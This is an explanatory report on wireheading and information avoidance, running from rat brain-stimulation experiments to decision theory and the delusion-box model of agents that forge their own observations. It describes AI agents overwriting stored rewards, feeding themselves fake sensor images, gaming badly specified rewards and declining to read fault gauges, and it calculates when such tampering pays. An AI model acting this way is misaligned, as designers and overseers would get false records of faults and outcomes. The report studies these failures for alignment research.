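# Wireheading and Information Avoidance: How Reward-Driven Agents Can Learn Not to See Bad News About Themselves

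## What wireheading is, and its milder forms

An agent wireheads when it raises its reward by controlling how that reward is measured or delivered, without achieving what the reward stands for. The agent can be a rat, a person, a robot or a computer program. The word comes from science fiction about people with wires in their brains, which drew on experiments on rats in the 1950s. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now use it for machines that learn from a numerical reward.

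Milder behaviour can have the same cause. Suppose a cleaning robot loses points whenever its camera detects dirt. It can keep its points by cleaning the floor, by altering the stored score, which is wireheading in the plain sense, or by pointing its camera at the ceiling. The last option is milder because the robot avoids bad news without breaking or rewriting anything. This is an example of *information avoidance*, which means declining free information, or failing to use it, because of what it might reveal. People do this too, for instance when they skip a free medical test.

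### From rats to machines

The psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner found the effect while looking for something else. The plan at McGill University had been to explore a sleep-control area in the midbrain, Olds recalled in an account reprinted in HedWeb's *James Olds*. According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999), the experiment began with a rat in an open field and a hand-held button that sent quarter-second bursts of current into its brain. Olds noticed that the rat kept returning to the spot where it had received the last burst. In later tests, rats in a box could press a lever to give themselves the current. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported that stimulating the septal area, deep in the forebrain, could serve as a reward.

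*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958), a later review, gives the numbers that made the work famous. The pedal in the box delivered only brain stimulation. With the current off, a rat stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, mostly because it lay in front of the box's only opening, and five times an hour or less after that. With a rewarding current, the rate rose to 200 or more in the first hour, and it reached 7,000 an hour at the most effective sites. One rat kept up more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. Well-fed rats crossed an electrified grid to reach the next lever, and they tolerated more painful foot shocks than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would tolerate to reach food.

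Olds used a maze to test whether a small box might simply produce a compulsive movement. On the first run of each day, before the rats had received any current that day, their average time to the goal fell from over 100 seconds to 12 by the fourth day. They had learned where the reward was and went to get it. Only some of the rats were insatiable, though. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus continued until they were physically exhausted, but rats with electrodes further forward in the brain slowed down. One of these pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had an hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when it had 24 hours.

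Larry Niven imagined a man in the rat's place in his novella "The Organleggers", published in *Galaxy* in January 1969 and later retitled "Death by Ecstasy". As SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025) retells it, a detective finds an old friend dead in an armchair, starved and still grinning, with an implant in his skull that had stimulated the pleasure centres of his brain. The story calls such a man a "current" addict, and the word "wirehead" may have come slightly later. In a Straight Dope forum thread, *Origin of "Wirehead"?*, one poster browsed the 1969 story and didn't find the word, but found it in Niven's "The Defenseless Dead" (1973). Another poster credits William Burroughs's *Naked Lunch* (1959) but gives no page reference. Anonymous forum posts are weak evidence, and the word's first use remains unsettled.

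In AI, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, define wireheading as an agent corrupting its own internal structure to get maximal reward without meeting the designer's goal. Their example is a cleaning agent that stores its reward somewhere in memory. If it can inspect and modify itself while running, it can find that address and write in the highest value. Unlike the rat, which needed an experimenter to give it access to its reward, a machine may have access from the start, because its memory, code and sensors are physical parts of the world it acts on. This is what "embedded" means in the paper's title. Most earlier theory had assumed a "dualistic" agent, one cleanly separated from its environment.

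### The parts of a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error, in which actions followed by more reward than expected become more frequent. At each step, the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward, which is a single number.

In this report, the *state* is how things actually are, including the agent's own condition. The agent's *own state* is the part that concerns the agent: its faults, resources and errors, and how well it is doing. An *observation* is what the agent's sensors receive, and it may not match the state. A *belief* is the set of probabilities the agent assigns to possible states, given what it has observed. A *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions.

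A good policy has to look beyond the next reward. In the standard formulation, which Majha and colleagues also use, the value of a policy π is the reward that the agent can expect over time if it follows that policy:

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\gamma_1 r_1 + \gamma_2 r_2 + \gamma_3 r_3 + \dots\right]$$

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over what might happen, and the γ's are weights with a finite sum, which usually make distant rewards count for less. A learning agent does not start out knowing this quantity. It works with a *value estimate*, a learned prediction of its future reward from a given situation, and corrects the estimate as it goes. The correction uses the *prediction error*, which, with the weights left out, is

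$$\delta = r + V_{\text{new}} - V_{\text{old}},$$

the reward received plus the new value estimate, minus the old one. A positive δ means that things went better than the agent had predicted, and it makes the preceding action more likely next time. An agent can therefore have a good moment without any reward at all, if its estimate of the future goes up.

The most important distinction for wireheading is between the intended reward and the implemented reward. The *intended reward* is what the designer wants the agent to achieve, and it concerns the actual state of the world, such as a clean floor. The *implemented reward* is the number the agent trains on, and it is usually computed from observations, such as a camera image with no dirt in it. Nobody would notice the difference as long as the camera covers the floor and works properly.

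Between the floor and the number lies a path:

state → sensor → observation → belief → value estimate → reward

There is dirt under the table (state). Light from it falls on the camera (sensor), which produces an image (observation). From the image and from earlier ones the robot concludes that the room is probably dirty (belief), and predicts few points in the near future (value estimate). Then the points arrive, or fail to (reward), and the robot adjusts its estimate. The order is that of the robot's processing. The reward itself may draw on any earlier stage of the path, and the choice of stage decides what the agent could gain by tampering. Majha and colleagues go through three cases, with s for the state, o for the observation, b for the belief and R for the function that turns one of them into a reward:

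$$r = R(s), \qquad r = R(o), \qquad r = R(b)$$

If the reward depends directly on the state, the robot gains nothing from a false image and probably loses some reward, since it will clean the wrong places. It can gain only by tampering with the reward itself. Textbook models often assume this kind of reward, but Majha and colleagues object that in the real world a reward always depends on some observation of the state, so false images can increase it. The remaining case is a *belief-dependent reward*, which depends on what the agent believes as well as on the actual state. A robot with such a reward gains by editing its beliefs, but it gains nothing by closing its eyes if it updates those beliefs properly, because closed eyes are no evidence of a clean floor.

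### Four places to interfere

An agent can interfere with this path at four points: the reward signal, the content of the observation, the choice of whether to observe, and how it uses the observation in its thinking. The six entries in Majha and colleagues' taxonomy cover these points only partly.

| Place of interference | What a cleaning robot might do | In the taxonomy of Majha and colleagues |
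|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Overwrite the stored score, or the function that computes it | Wireheading, with two entries: reward signal and reward function |
| Content of the observation | Feed itself images of a clean floor | Wireheading, with two entries: observation signal and the mapping from state to observation |
| Choice whether to observe | Close its eyes, or turn its camera away | No entry, though the eye-closing robot appears as an example |
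| Use of the observation in thought | See the dirt and plan as if there were none | Partly: overwriting the belief, or the routine that updates it, counts as wireheading |

An agent can falsify a single item or the process that produces such items. For example, it can replace the image that has just come in, or it can alter the mapping so that every state of the room produces the same pleasing image. A hypothetical device that replaces incoming images is called a delusion box.

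Majha and colleagues simulated the four kinds of tampering in the upper half of the table. They used AIXIjs, a program that approximates AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that always takes the action with the highest expected reward. The agent moved around a square grid, between 7 and 20 tiles on a side, looking for a tile that dispensed reward. It received a small penalty for each move and a large one for hitting a wall. One blue tile let the agent tamper with its reward. In the simplest version, stepping on the tile set the agent's reward from then on to the largest whole number that the programming language handles safely, about 10¹⁶. In other versions, the tile rewrote the reward function or made every place look full of reward. Agents with little computing power sometimes failed to use the blue tile, but agents that planned far enough ahead used it consistently.

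That result follows almost directly from the setup, because the agents knew the layout from the start, except for the dispenser's position, and the experimenters had put in the shortcut. The simulations confirm that tampering is the best plan under such a reward for an agent able to work it out, but they don't show whether an agent that learns by trial and error would ever find the tile. Majha and colleagues also did not simulate tampering with beliefs, and they leave open whether an agent that updates its beliefs perfectly could do it. They worry that even such an agent stores its beliefs somewhere, and that a sufficiently capable one could edit the storage.

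Whether the eye-closing robot is wireheading is debatable, but it seems not to be. Majha and colleagues hold that an agent wireheads when its actions affect anything on the path other than the state. One can argue that closing the eyes does this, since it changes the observation and not the floor. But the position of an eyelid or a camera can also be treated as part of the state, the camera still accurately records whatever is in front of it, and a perfectly dualistic agent could also close its eyes. This second reading seems better, partly because locking the robot's memory and code would stop it from forging its score or its images but not from looking away.

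The taxonomy doesn't cover inattention either, for a similar reason. Overwriting a belief about the dirt counts as tampering, but an agent can hold the correct belief, never consult it when planning, and so act on the more comfortable assumption without altering any part. Turning away from the dirt and not thinking about it are the milder forms of wireheading, and they take much less skill than rewriting one's own memory.

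### Wireheading and badly specified rewards

An agent can also get undeserved reward without tampering with the scoring, if its designers reward the wrong behavior. This is usually called specification gaming. In a well-known case, an AI playing a boat-racing game learned to circle one spot and collect an incidental reward over and over instead of heading for the finish line.

Majha and colleagues distinguish wireheading from specification gaming by asking which would remain if the designer had written the reward function perfectly. Specification gaming would disappear because it depends on flaws in that function, but an agent could still wirehead by corrupting the observations the function evaluates, replacing the function, or hijacking its output signal. They focus mainly on cases where tampering is the rational choice for the agent, which excludes a sensor that merely breaks in the agent's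 favour.

They also conjecture that specification gaming and wireheading are the only two ways in which an agent's goals can diverge from its designer's. This division seems too neat, because the robot with its eyes shut fits both descriptions about equally well. Its designer wrote "no dirt seen" and meant "no dirt", which is a flaw in the specification. But the designer could hardly have written "no dirt" directly, since a machine has access to the floor only through its sensors, and the robot exploits that dependence.

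Majha and colleagues concede that their definition also covers some behaviour a designer would welcome. A robot that improves how it gathers data changes its own observations, just as a robot that forges them does. But wiping a smeared lens is not wireheading in any useful sense, even if the score goes up afterwards. The difference is whether the agent gets closer to the intended reward, so the definition has to keep the clause about not achieving what the reward stands for.

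### The robot and the fault gauge

A small example can help show when avoiding information increases an agent's reward. A robot about to start a job has a 0.2 chance of having a fault. It can first read a gauge that always shows correctly whether it has one. Reading the gauge doesn't reduce its reward, and it can repair a fault only if it has found it there. The robot earns 10 from the job if it has no fault, 0 if it has an unrepaired fault, and 6 if it finds and repairs a fault, since the repair uses up part of the reward.

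The fault is part of the robot's own state, the reading is an observation, and 0.2 is the probability the robot assigns to a fault before it looks. The policy determines whether the robot looks and what it does after each reading. The robot can also interfere in all four ways. It could write a 10 into its record of earnings, or cover the dial with a picture of a healthy reading. It could start work without reading the dial. Or it could see the fault on the dial and plan the job as though it had seen nothing.

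The figures 10, 0 and 6 are the intended reward. The implemented reward may be the same, or it may also depend on something else, such as how sound the robot believes it is. Reading the gauge is free and takes no time, so if a robot regularly leaves it unread, the reason must be what the robot is rewarded for or how it learned.

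## When an agent does better by not knowing

The statistician I. J. Good proved in "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967) that an agent that cares only about outcomes can expect to do at least as well by making a free observation before it acts as by acting at once. Frank Ramsey had the idea in the 1920s. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Ramsey sketched a version of the proof in two manuscript pages, which were published only in 1990 as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. An agent that does better by not reading its gauge must violate at least one of the proof's assumptions.

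### Good's theorem

Write s for a state, o for an observation, a for an act, and u(a, s) for the *utility* of an act in a state, meaning how much the agent values the outcome. An agent that decides now picks the act with the highest average utility over the states:

$$V_{\text{now}} = \max_a \sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s)$$

An agent that looks before deciding can pick a different act after each observation:

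$$V_{\text{look}} = \sum_o P(o)\,\max_a \sum_s P(s\mid o)\,u(a,s)$$

For the proof, let a* be the best act for an agent that decides now. After any observation the agent can still do a*, so the best act at that point is worth at least as much as a*. The same holds when both values are averaged over the observations, each weighted by its probability. The average value of a* is its value before looking, because P(s) is the average of the P(s | o) under the same weights. So V_look is at least V_now, and it is higher if some possible observation would make another act strictly better than a*.

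Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government choosing taxes. A government that can set a separate tax regime for each state in the country can raise total income at least as much as one limited to a single regime, since it can always choose the same regime everywhere. The theorem concerns only expectations, so a tip at the racetrack can still mislead the person who listens to it.

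The robot from the previous section has a 0.2 chance of a fault. If it starts work without looking, it can expect

$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8.$$

If it reads the gauge and repairs any fault it finds, it can expect

$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 6 = 9.2.$$

The reading's *value of information* is therefore 1.2. The theorem assumes that the same acts are available before and after the observation, whereas this robot can repair only a fault it has found. But the figures stay the same if it can also order a repair without the reading and earn 6 whether or not it has a fault, because 6 is less than the 8 it expects with neither a reading nor a repair.

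With that option added, if the probability of a fault is q, looking is worth 10 − 4q, and not looking is worth 10(1 − q) or 6, whichever is larger. The value of the reading is therefore 6q until q reaches 0.4, and 4(1 − q) after that. It peaks at 2.4, where working and repairing are worth the same, and falls to zero when the robot is already certain whether there is a fault. Plotted against q, the value of not looking slopes down and then runs flat. This makes it a *convex* curve, one that never rises above a straight line joining two of its points. The value of looking is the straight line joining its ends. Skyrms also proves the theorem from this geometry.

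The theorem assumes the following:

- Utility depends on the act and the state, and not on what the agent observes or believes.
- Looking is free. Ahmed and Salow count time and missed opportunities as costs, as well as money.
- Looking leaves the state and the available acts as they were. Skyrms's counterexample comes from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure.
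- The decision to look is not itself evidence about the state.
- The agent is certain that it will update correctly, so that its new probabilities will equal its old ones conditional on what it has observed. A prisoner who expects a worm in his brain to make him believe the opposite of what he sees has no reason to look.
- The agent is certain that it will then choose the best act by its present utilities. A compulsive loser who understands the evidence and picks the worst act would do better without it.
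- The possible observations exclude one another, and the agent can tell which one it has made.
- The agent maximises expected utility.

### A penalty for seeing the fault

Suppose the designer takes c points from the robot whenever the gauge shows a fault. Perhaps the designer wants fewer faults and counts them by counting bad readings. Looking is now worth

$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times (6 - c) = 9.2 - 0.2c,$$

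and not looking is still worth 8. The robot avoids the gauge once c exceeds 6.

The threshold doesn't depend on how common faults are, as long as they are rare enough that an uninformed robot would go to work. If there is a fault, a robot that looks gains 6 from the repair and loses c. If there is no fault, looking changes nothing. Making faults rarer shrinks the expected gain and the expected loss in the same proportion, so a more reliable robot looks away at the same values of c.

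At c = 7, reading the gauge is worth 7.8 and leaving it unread is worth 8, so the robot doesn't read it. The designer's records then contain no faults, even though a fifth of the jobs fail. The designer loses 1.2 per job in intended reward. If the designer had charged c for every fault, seen or unseen, both options would have lost 0.2c, and reading the gauge would still have been better by 1.2.

The penalty breaks the first assumption in the list, because the robot's reward now depends on the observation as well as on the state and the act. Skyrms counts information as free only if the utility of a consequence stays the same whatever the experiment shows. By that standard, the information from a gauge may not be free even if reading it takes no time or money.

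Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives a case that involves no designer. A reader prefers a crime novel to a biography because she enjoys suspense. If she learned from a plot summary who the villain was, she would prefer the biography, so she sensibly avoids the summary. One commenter on the post replied that reading a novel with a known ending is a different act from reading it in suspense. That may be the better description, but then reading the summary removes one of her options, and the theorem doesn't cover that either.

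### Rewards that depend on belief

A robot's reward could depend on what it believes, much as the reader's enjoyment depends on what she knows. Leaving the job's payoff aside, let p be the probability the robot assigns to being sound, starting at 0.8. Reading the gauge will move p to 1 with probability 0.8 and to 0 with probability 0.2. A less precise gauge might move p to 0.9 with probability 0.8 and to 0.4 with probability 0.2. In both cases, the average value of p after the reading is 0.8, the same as before. This holds for any agent that expects to update correctly, because an agent that expected to become more confident on average should already be more confident.

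The robot therefore can't expect either looking or not looking to make it more confident. It can only choose how far its belief will spread out, and whether more spread raises its expected reward depends on the shape of the reward function.

| Reward | No reading | Imprecise gauge | Exact gauge |
|---|---|---|---|
| √p | 0.894 | 0.885 | 0.800 |
| p | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| p² | 0.640 | 0.680 | 0.800 |

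With √p, the robot prefers not to look. Good news would raise its reward from 0.894 to 1, while bad news would lower it to 0. Good news is four times as likely, but that isn't enough to make up for the larger potential loss. With p², the robot has less to lose and more to gain than with √p, so it looks. With plain p, it has no preference.

The general rule is Jensen's inequality. For a convex function f and an uncertain quantity X,

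$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)] \ge f(\mathbb{E}[X]),$$

and for a *concave* function, which bends the other way as √p does, the inequality reverses. An agent with a concave reward for its beliefs avoids information, and an agent with a convex one seeks it. The earlier point about closed eyes therefore needs a qualification, since they can spare a robot with a concave reward a gamble that it dislikes.

Information that can improve decisions gives an agent a reason to look, because the value of the best act is a convex function of belief. Suppose the robot earns its usual payoff from the job and also receives a comfort reward of k√p, after it has had the chance to read the gauge but before any repair. Reading the gauge gains it 1.2 from better decisions and reduces its comfort reward by 0.094k. It therefore leaves the gauge unread only when k exceeds about 12.7, and with a smaller k it behaves as it would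 without the comfort reward.

Economists developed this idea to describe hope and dread. In "Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings" (2001), Andrew Caplin and John Leahy extended the standard theory so that a person's wellbeing today can depend on what she expects tomorrow. Someone who dreads an operation, for example, suffers before it happens. Botond Kőszegi applied the approach to medicine in "Health Anxiety and Patient Behavior" (2003). A patient in his model may avoid the doctor for fear of bad news, even though she judges the risk correctly and knows that the visit would improve her treatment.

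People in these models still update their beliefs correctly, so they can avoid news but can't talk themselves into optimism. Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker dropped that restriction in "Optimal Expectations" (2005). Their agent starts with whatever beliefs give it the highest average wellbeing, counting both its pleasure in looking forward and the results of the decisions those beliefs lead to. It then treats those beliefs as accurate. They argue that some optimism usually leaves the agent better off, because a small bias immediately makes looking forward more pleasant and worsens the results of its decisions very little if those decisions were already close to the best ones.

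Suppose a reading takes the robot time worth 0.3. The robot will look as long as it believes the reading is worth more than that, which is the case when it gives a fault a probability above 0.05. Optimism could raise its confidence in its own soundness from 80 per cent to just under 95 per cent without changing what it does. Above that, it stops looking because it no longer expects the reading to be worth the time. Optimism can therefore cause information avoidance even in an agent that doesn't mind bad news.

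*On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (Hyland and Albarracin, 2025) models an agent that weighs the utility of holding a belief against a penalty for moving to it. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. For a robot that starts out 80 per cent sure that it is sound, the penalty for becoming certain of this is ln(1/0.8), about 0.22, and the penalty for becoming certain of a fault is ln(1/0.2), about 1.61. The penalty for the bad news is about seven times as large only because the robot expected it less. If the robot had started out 80 per cent sure of a fault, the good news would carry the larger penalty. The penalty therefore explains why an agent might cling to its views, but only the utility of the belief can explain why it would avoid bad news in particular.

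In simulations, Hyland and Albarracin reproduce confirmation bias, one-sided searches for evidence, and growing polarization between two groups. They argue that such biases can be sensible adaptations to the real downsides of updating beliefs. The match is only qualitative, though, and many other models would produce similar patterns. They also concede that nobody knows how much the energy the brain uses to update beliefs contributes to the resistance to updating them.

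### Leaving the decision to a later self

An agent that gathers information before it acts leaves the decision to its later, better-informed self. This is usually an advantage, but not if the later self will have different goals or will misuse what it has learned.

In "Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device" (2000), Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti studied a person who gives extra weight to the present and must decide how much to learn about the later harm from something pleasant. Suppose a cigarette tomorrow will give a smoker 4 units of pleasure and, years later, cause either 6 or 14 units of harm, with equal chances. Today she weighs pleasure and harm equally, so she wants to abstain in either case. But tomorrow she will give the harm only half its weight.

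If she stays ignorant, tomorrow she will weigh 4 against half of 10 and abstain. If she finds out that the harm is 14, she will also abstain. If she finds out that it is only 6, she will weigh 4 against 3 and smoke, which she values today as a loss of 2. Free and accurate information is therefore worth −1 to her today. She has reason to avoid the *good* news that smoking is less harmful than she feared. Tomorrow's self would value the same information at 0.5.

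Ulysses has a different reason to distrust his future self. In Skyrms's telling, he expects the sirens' song to stop him believing that the rocks are dangerous, though he knows they will be just as dangerous afterwards. The song would change his beliefs without giving him any evidence, while leaving his goals the same. So he arranges not to hear it, and to be unable to act on it if he does.

An agent can have such doubts even if its thinking has never gone wrong. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, points out that Good's proof requires the agent to be certain that it will update correctly, and that hardly anyone should be certain of this, since a stroke, for example, could prevent it. Suppose our robot can order a repair without looking, and thinks there is a chance e that it will read the gauge the wrong way round. If it does, it will repair a sound machine or run a faulty one,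 with an expected value of 4.8. The expected value of looking is then 9.2 − 4.4e, which falls below the 8 it expects from ordering the repair without looking once e exceeds about 0.27. The robot should then refuse the reading, even if it would have read the gauge correctly. Neth also notes that the proof doesn't carry over to deciding what someone else should learn before they act.

Blurred vision can make even an agent that updates perfectly worse off for looking. Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock with a single hand that can point to any of 60 positions. A glance narrows the hand's position only to three neighbouring ones. If the hand is at 53, the viewer knows only that it is at 52, 53 or 54, and so thinks there is a two-in-three chance that the number is even. In the same way, the viewer will think any odd number is probably even and any even number is probably odd. If a bet on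 either odd or even costs 60 cents and pays a dollar, someone who hasn't looked will decline both bets, but someone who has looked will always buy the losing one.

The example works only if the viewer cannot tell exactly what evidence the glance has given her. If she could, she would work out that the hand must be in the middle of the three positions. She must also spread her confidence fairly evenly, giving each neighbouring position more than 25 per cent. If she gave the middle position 80 per cent, looking would be worthwhile. Ahmed and Salow claim only that sight could work this way. They conclude that looking is valuable when it makes the agent's act depend on the true answer to a question, which a glance at this clock does not do.

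An agent that values certainty can also come into conflict with its later self. In a lottery with tickets numbered 1 to 100, many people would rather have $5 million if the winning number is between 2 and 11 than $1 million if it is between 1 and 11. If both options also pay $1 million for any number from 12 to 100, the second becomes a sure $1 million, and many of the same people switch to it. This is the Allais paradox, and no expected-utility maximiser can have both preferences.

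Suppose such a person can find out, before choosing, whether the number is above 11. If it is, her choice makes no difference. If it is 11 or lower, the two problems become identical, and she has no reason to choose differently in them. She may therefore end up with the option she now rejects in at least one of the problems, which gives her a reason to refuse the information in that problem. Some decision theorists take this as proof that her preferences are irrational, while others defend them. Ahmed and Salow leave the dispute open.

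### Managing the news

In all these cases, the act of looking provides no evidence about the state. Philosophers disagree about what an agent should do when its own acts are evidence about things it can't change. *Evidential decision theory* values an act by how good the agent would expect things to be if it learned that it had done the act. *Causal decision theory* counts only what the act causes. Weirich (2015), in his review *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, describes this as a choice between good news and good effects.

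The standard test is Newcomb's problem. A clear box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the closed one. A reliable predictor has already put the million in if she expected the agent to take only the closed box. If she is right 90 per cent of the time, the expected payoff is $900,000 for taking only the closed box and $101,000 for taking both. The evidential theorist therefore takes only the closed box. The causal theorist takes both, reasoning that the million is already there or it isn't, and that taking both adds $1,000 either way.

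In *Causal decision theory*, first published in 1981, David Lewis (1988) objected that evidential decision theory "commends an irrational policy of managing the news", in which the agent picks the act that gives it good news about something it can't influence. Elsewhere he wrote that the theory "commends the ostrich as rational".

Such an agent may refuse to look. Skyrms supposes that the experimenter offers a free peek into the closed box, and that the predictor is just as accurate for people who get this offer. An evidential agent knows that after the peek it would take both boxes whatever it saw, because its choice would no longer be evidence about what the closed box contains. Before it looks, however, the prospect of taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty, so it declines the peek. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) shows that it would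 even pay a dollar to stop the experimenter from revealing the contents.

Defenders of evidential decision theory don't think this proves Lewis's charge that it manages the news. The agent wants to take one box later and knows it won't if it has seen inside, so it spends money to avoid looking. The smoker avoids information for a similar reason. Defenders also point out that people who take one box tend to end up rich. Functional decision theory, a newer rival, also recommends taking one box, because it holds that the agent controls the decision procedure the predictor examined. That theory doesn't value an act as news, so taking one box isn't a sure sign of managing the news.

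Isaacs and Levinstein therefore built a case in which avoiding information does not protect any later decision. John's captors toss a fair coin and will free him if it lands heads or torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is red with probability 0.9 after tails and 0.1 after heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay a dollar to make any later light red too. His captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he will make the same choice each time he sees red.

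John now sees a red light. If he is someone who doesn't pay, he should put the chance of torture at 0.9. If he is someone who does, this may be the second round, and he may have rigged the light himself, which would make it uninformative. He should then put the chance at about 0.87, so an evidential agent pays. But the captors torture people who pay exactly as often as people who don't, so John's dollar only makes bad news less informative.

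Several replies are available to the theory's defenders, and they work better for Newcomb's problem than for John's:

- Ellery Eells argued that an agent can feel its own inclination before it acts. This "tickle" already carries whatever news the act would bring, so the theory would no longer recommend one box. It doesn't help John, whose estimate depends on what he actually does in the other round.
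- One could require an act to look best even after the agent takes into account that it is about to do it. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that this would probably stop John from paying, but object that such rules sometimes forbid every option. Skyrms objects that the rule asks the agent to use free information about itself, which an evidential agent may have reason to refuse.
- Some philosophers deny that evidence about one's own place in time can bear on how the coin fell. On this view paying brings John no comfort. Isaacs and Levinstein answer by making one light bright and the other dim, in random order, so that no two experiences are alike. The figures 0.9 and 0.87 come from this version.
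- Arif Ahmed, whose *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021) defends the view, would reserve the ostrich label for theories that recommend altering one's beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem wonderful. An evidential agent has no use for the pill, because swallowing it is no evidence that things are going well.

The last reply distinguishes evidential agents from agents with belief-dependent rewards, which might well take the pill. John wants to escape torture and does not value feeling safe for its own sake. Even so, he gives something up for a sign of safety that does not make him safer. Lewis's charge seems justified here, whatever the right answer to Newcomb's problem is.

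Causal theorists may have a version of the problem too. Skyrms argued that Good's theorem holds for their theory, but Schwarz describes a predictor who puts $1 in a black box if she expects the agent to look out of the window, and $2 in a white box if she doesn't. An agent that thinks both predictions equally likely can take the white box and expect $1. If it looks, it will conclude that she foresaw this and take the black box. Before looking, it values that box at only 50 cents, so it chooses not to look. Gallow argues in *The causal decision theorist's guide to managing the news* that causal theorists should manage one kind of news after all. Evidence that an act is in a position to improve the world gives a reason for the act, but evidence that the world is already good does not.

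### Optimal and mistaken avoidance

Imagine two robots that never read their gauges and earn 8 points per job. The first would lose 7 points for each bad reading, which would bring its reward down to 7.8 points per job if it looked, so it is right not to look. The second would lose only 5 points for each bad reading and would earn 8.2 per job if it looked, so not looking forgoes 0.2 points per job of the reward it is trained on. It may overestimate the penalty, or a few bad readings early on may have led it to avoid the gauge, which is one of the learning errors that a later section covers.

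Watching the robots work won't show which of them is avoiding the gauge by mistake. One way to find out is to give each robot the correct figures for its own reward and its chance of a fault, and enough time to calculate. If it then starts reading the gauge, it was making a mistake. If it still refuses, avoiding the gauge is optimal for the reward it has.

The test is harder to apply when an agent's beliefs or wants are in dispute. Brunnermeier and Parker's optimist is right to avoid the gauge given its own beliefs, and those beliefs may even serve its wellbeing, but correct figures would remove the optimism and could lead it to read the gauge again. The smoker's ignorance is optimal by the preferences they have when planning, but a nuisance by the ones they have with a cigarette in hand. An agent that follows evidential decision theory and pays to stay ignorant has calculated correctly,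 so a critic has to object to the theory.

The two robots need different fixes. Better learning or planning could correct the robot with the 5-point penalty, but it would make the robot with the 7-point penalty avoid its gauge more reliably. That robot would have a reason to look only if its situation or its reward changed.

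## Agents that replace what they observe

A robot that loses points for bad readings can avoid the loss by not reading its gauge. If it had more control over its sensors, it could make the gauge show a perfect result every time. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) considers four kinds of agent with such control and argues that three of them would use it.

### The delusion box

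Ring and Orseau imagine a device between the agent and the rest of the world, which they call the inner environment. The inner environment sends out an observation o′, the device applies a function d to it, and the agent receives

$$o = d(o').$$

Each of the agent's actions has two parts, an ordinary act in the inner environment and a program d that the agent writes for the device, called the *delusion box*, to run. At first the box passes every observation through unchanged. A cleaning robot could reprogram it to turn every image into one of a clean floor, and nothing in the room could undo this, because the inner environment has no access to the program. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) describes the delusion box as, in a sense, a formalization of wireheading.

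The agents are variations on AIXI, the idealised agent that Majha and colleagues approximated in their simulations. Each agent considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and assigns each program a prior probability. It discards any program whose output contradicts what the agent has observed. The agent doesn't know at the start that it has a delusion box, and P(DB) is the probability it currently assigns to having one.

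The agents differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight the future. In the table, h is the history of actions and observations so far, and ρ(h) is the total prior probability of the programs that fit this history.

| Agent | Utility u(h) | Weight on future steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward r, a number from 0 to 1 | The next m steps count equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the moment when the observations meet the goal, otherwise 0 | Each step of delay halves the value |
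| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicts its next observation correctly, otherwise 0 | The next m steps count equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h) | Only the step m steps ahead counts |

None of these functions refers to the inner environment itself. An agent could score well on any of the first three while the room stayed dirty.

The reward-seeking agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can program the box to replace that number with 1 at every step. The only risk is that it has no box and the attempt achieves nothing. To find out when the attempt is worthwhile, Ring and Orseau make every assumption as unfavourable to the box as possible. An agent that tries to use the box gets 1 per step if the box exists, and at least 0 if it doesn't:

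$$V_{\text{box}} \ge P(DB)$$

An agent that doesn't try can expect some average reward r̄ if the box exists, and at most 1 if it doesn't:

$$V_{\text{no box}} \le P(DB)\,\bar r + 1 - P(DB)$$

Using the box is certainly better once the lower limit on its value exceeds the upper limit on the alternative. Collecting the terms in P(DB) gives P(DB)(2 − r̄) > 1, or

$$P(DB) > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent with an average reward of 0.5 will therefore use the box by the time it is 67 per cent sure that it has one. With an average reward of 0.9, the threshold is 91 per cent. The robot that reads its gauge and repairs its faults earns 9.2 out of a possible 10, so its threshold is about 93 per cent. Agents that are doing well need more evidence because they have less to gain. But the threshold is below 100 per cent for any agent with an average reward below 1, so enough evidence will always take the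 agent past it.

These figures are upper limits, and a real agent would probably switch much earlier. An agent that expected r̄ with or without a box would switch once P(DB) exceeded r̄, even if a failed attempt earned it nothing. If it could try the box for one step and return to work when nothing happened, a small probability would be enough to make it try.

The goal-seeking agent can reach its goal by working in the room, or it can have the box print the observations that would show the goal achieved. Suppose the work takes l steps and the shortest convincing forgery takes k. The work is worth 2^−l to the agent and the forgery at least P(DB) × 2^−k, so the agent uses the box once

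$$P(DB) > 2^{\,k-l}.$$

If cleaning the room takes ten steps and faking a clean room takes three, the threshold is 2^−7, or less than 1 per cent. The threshold halves with each step that faking saves, so the agent needs less evidence.

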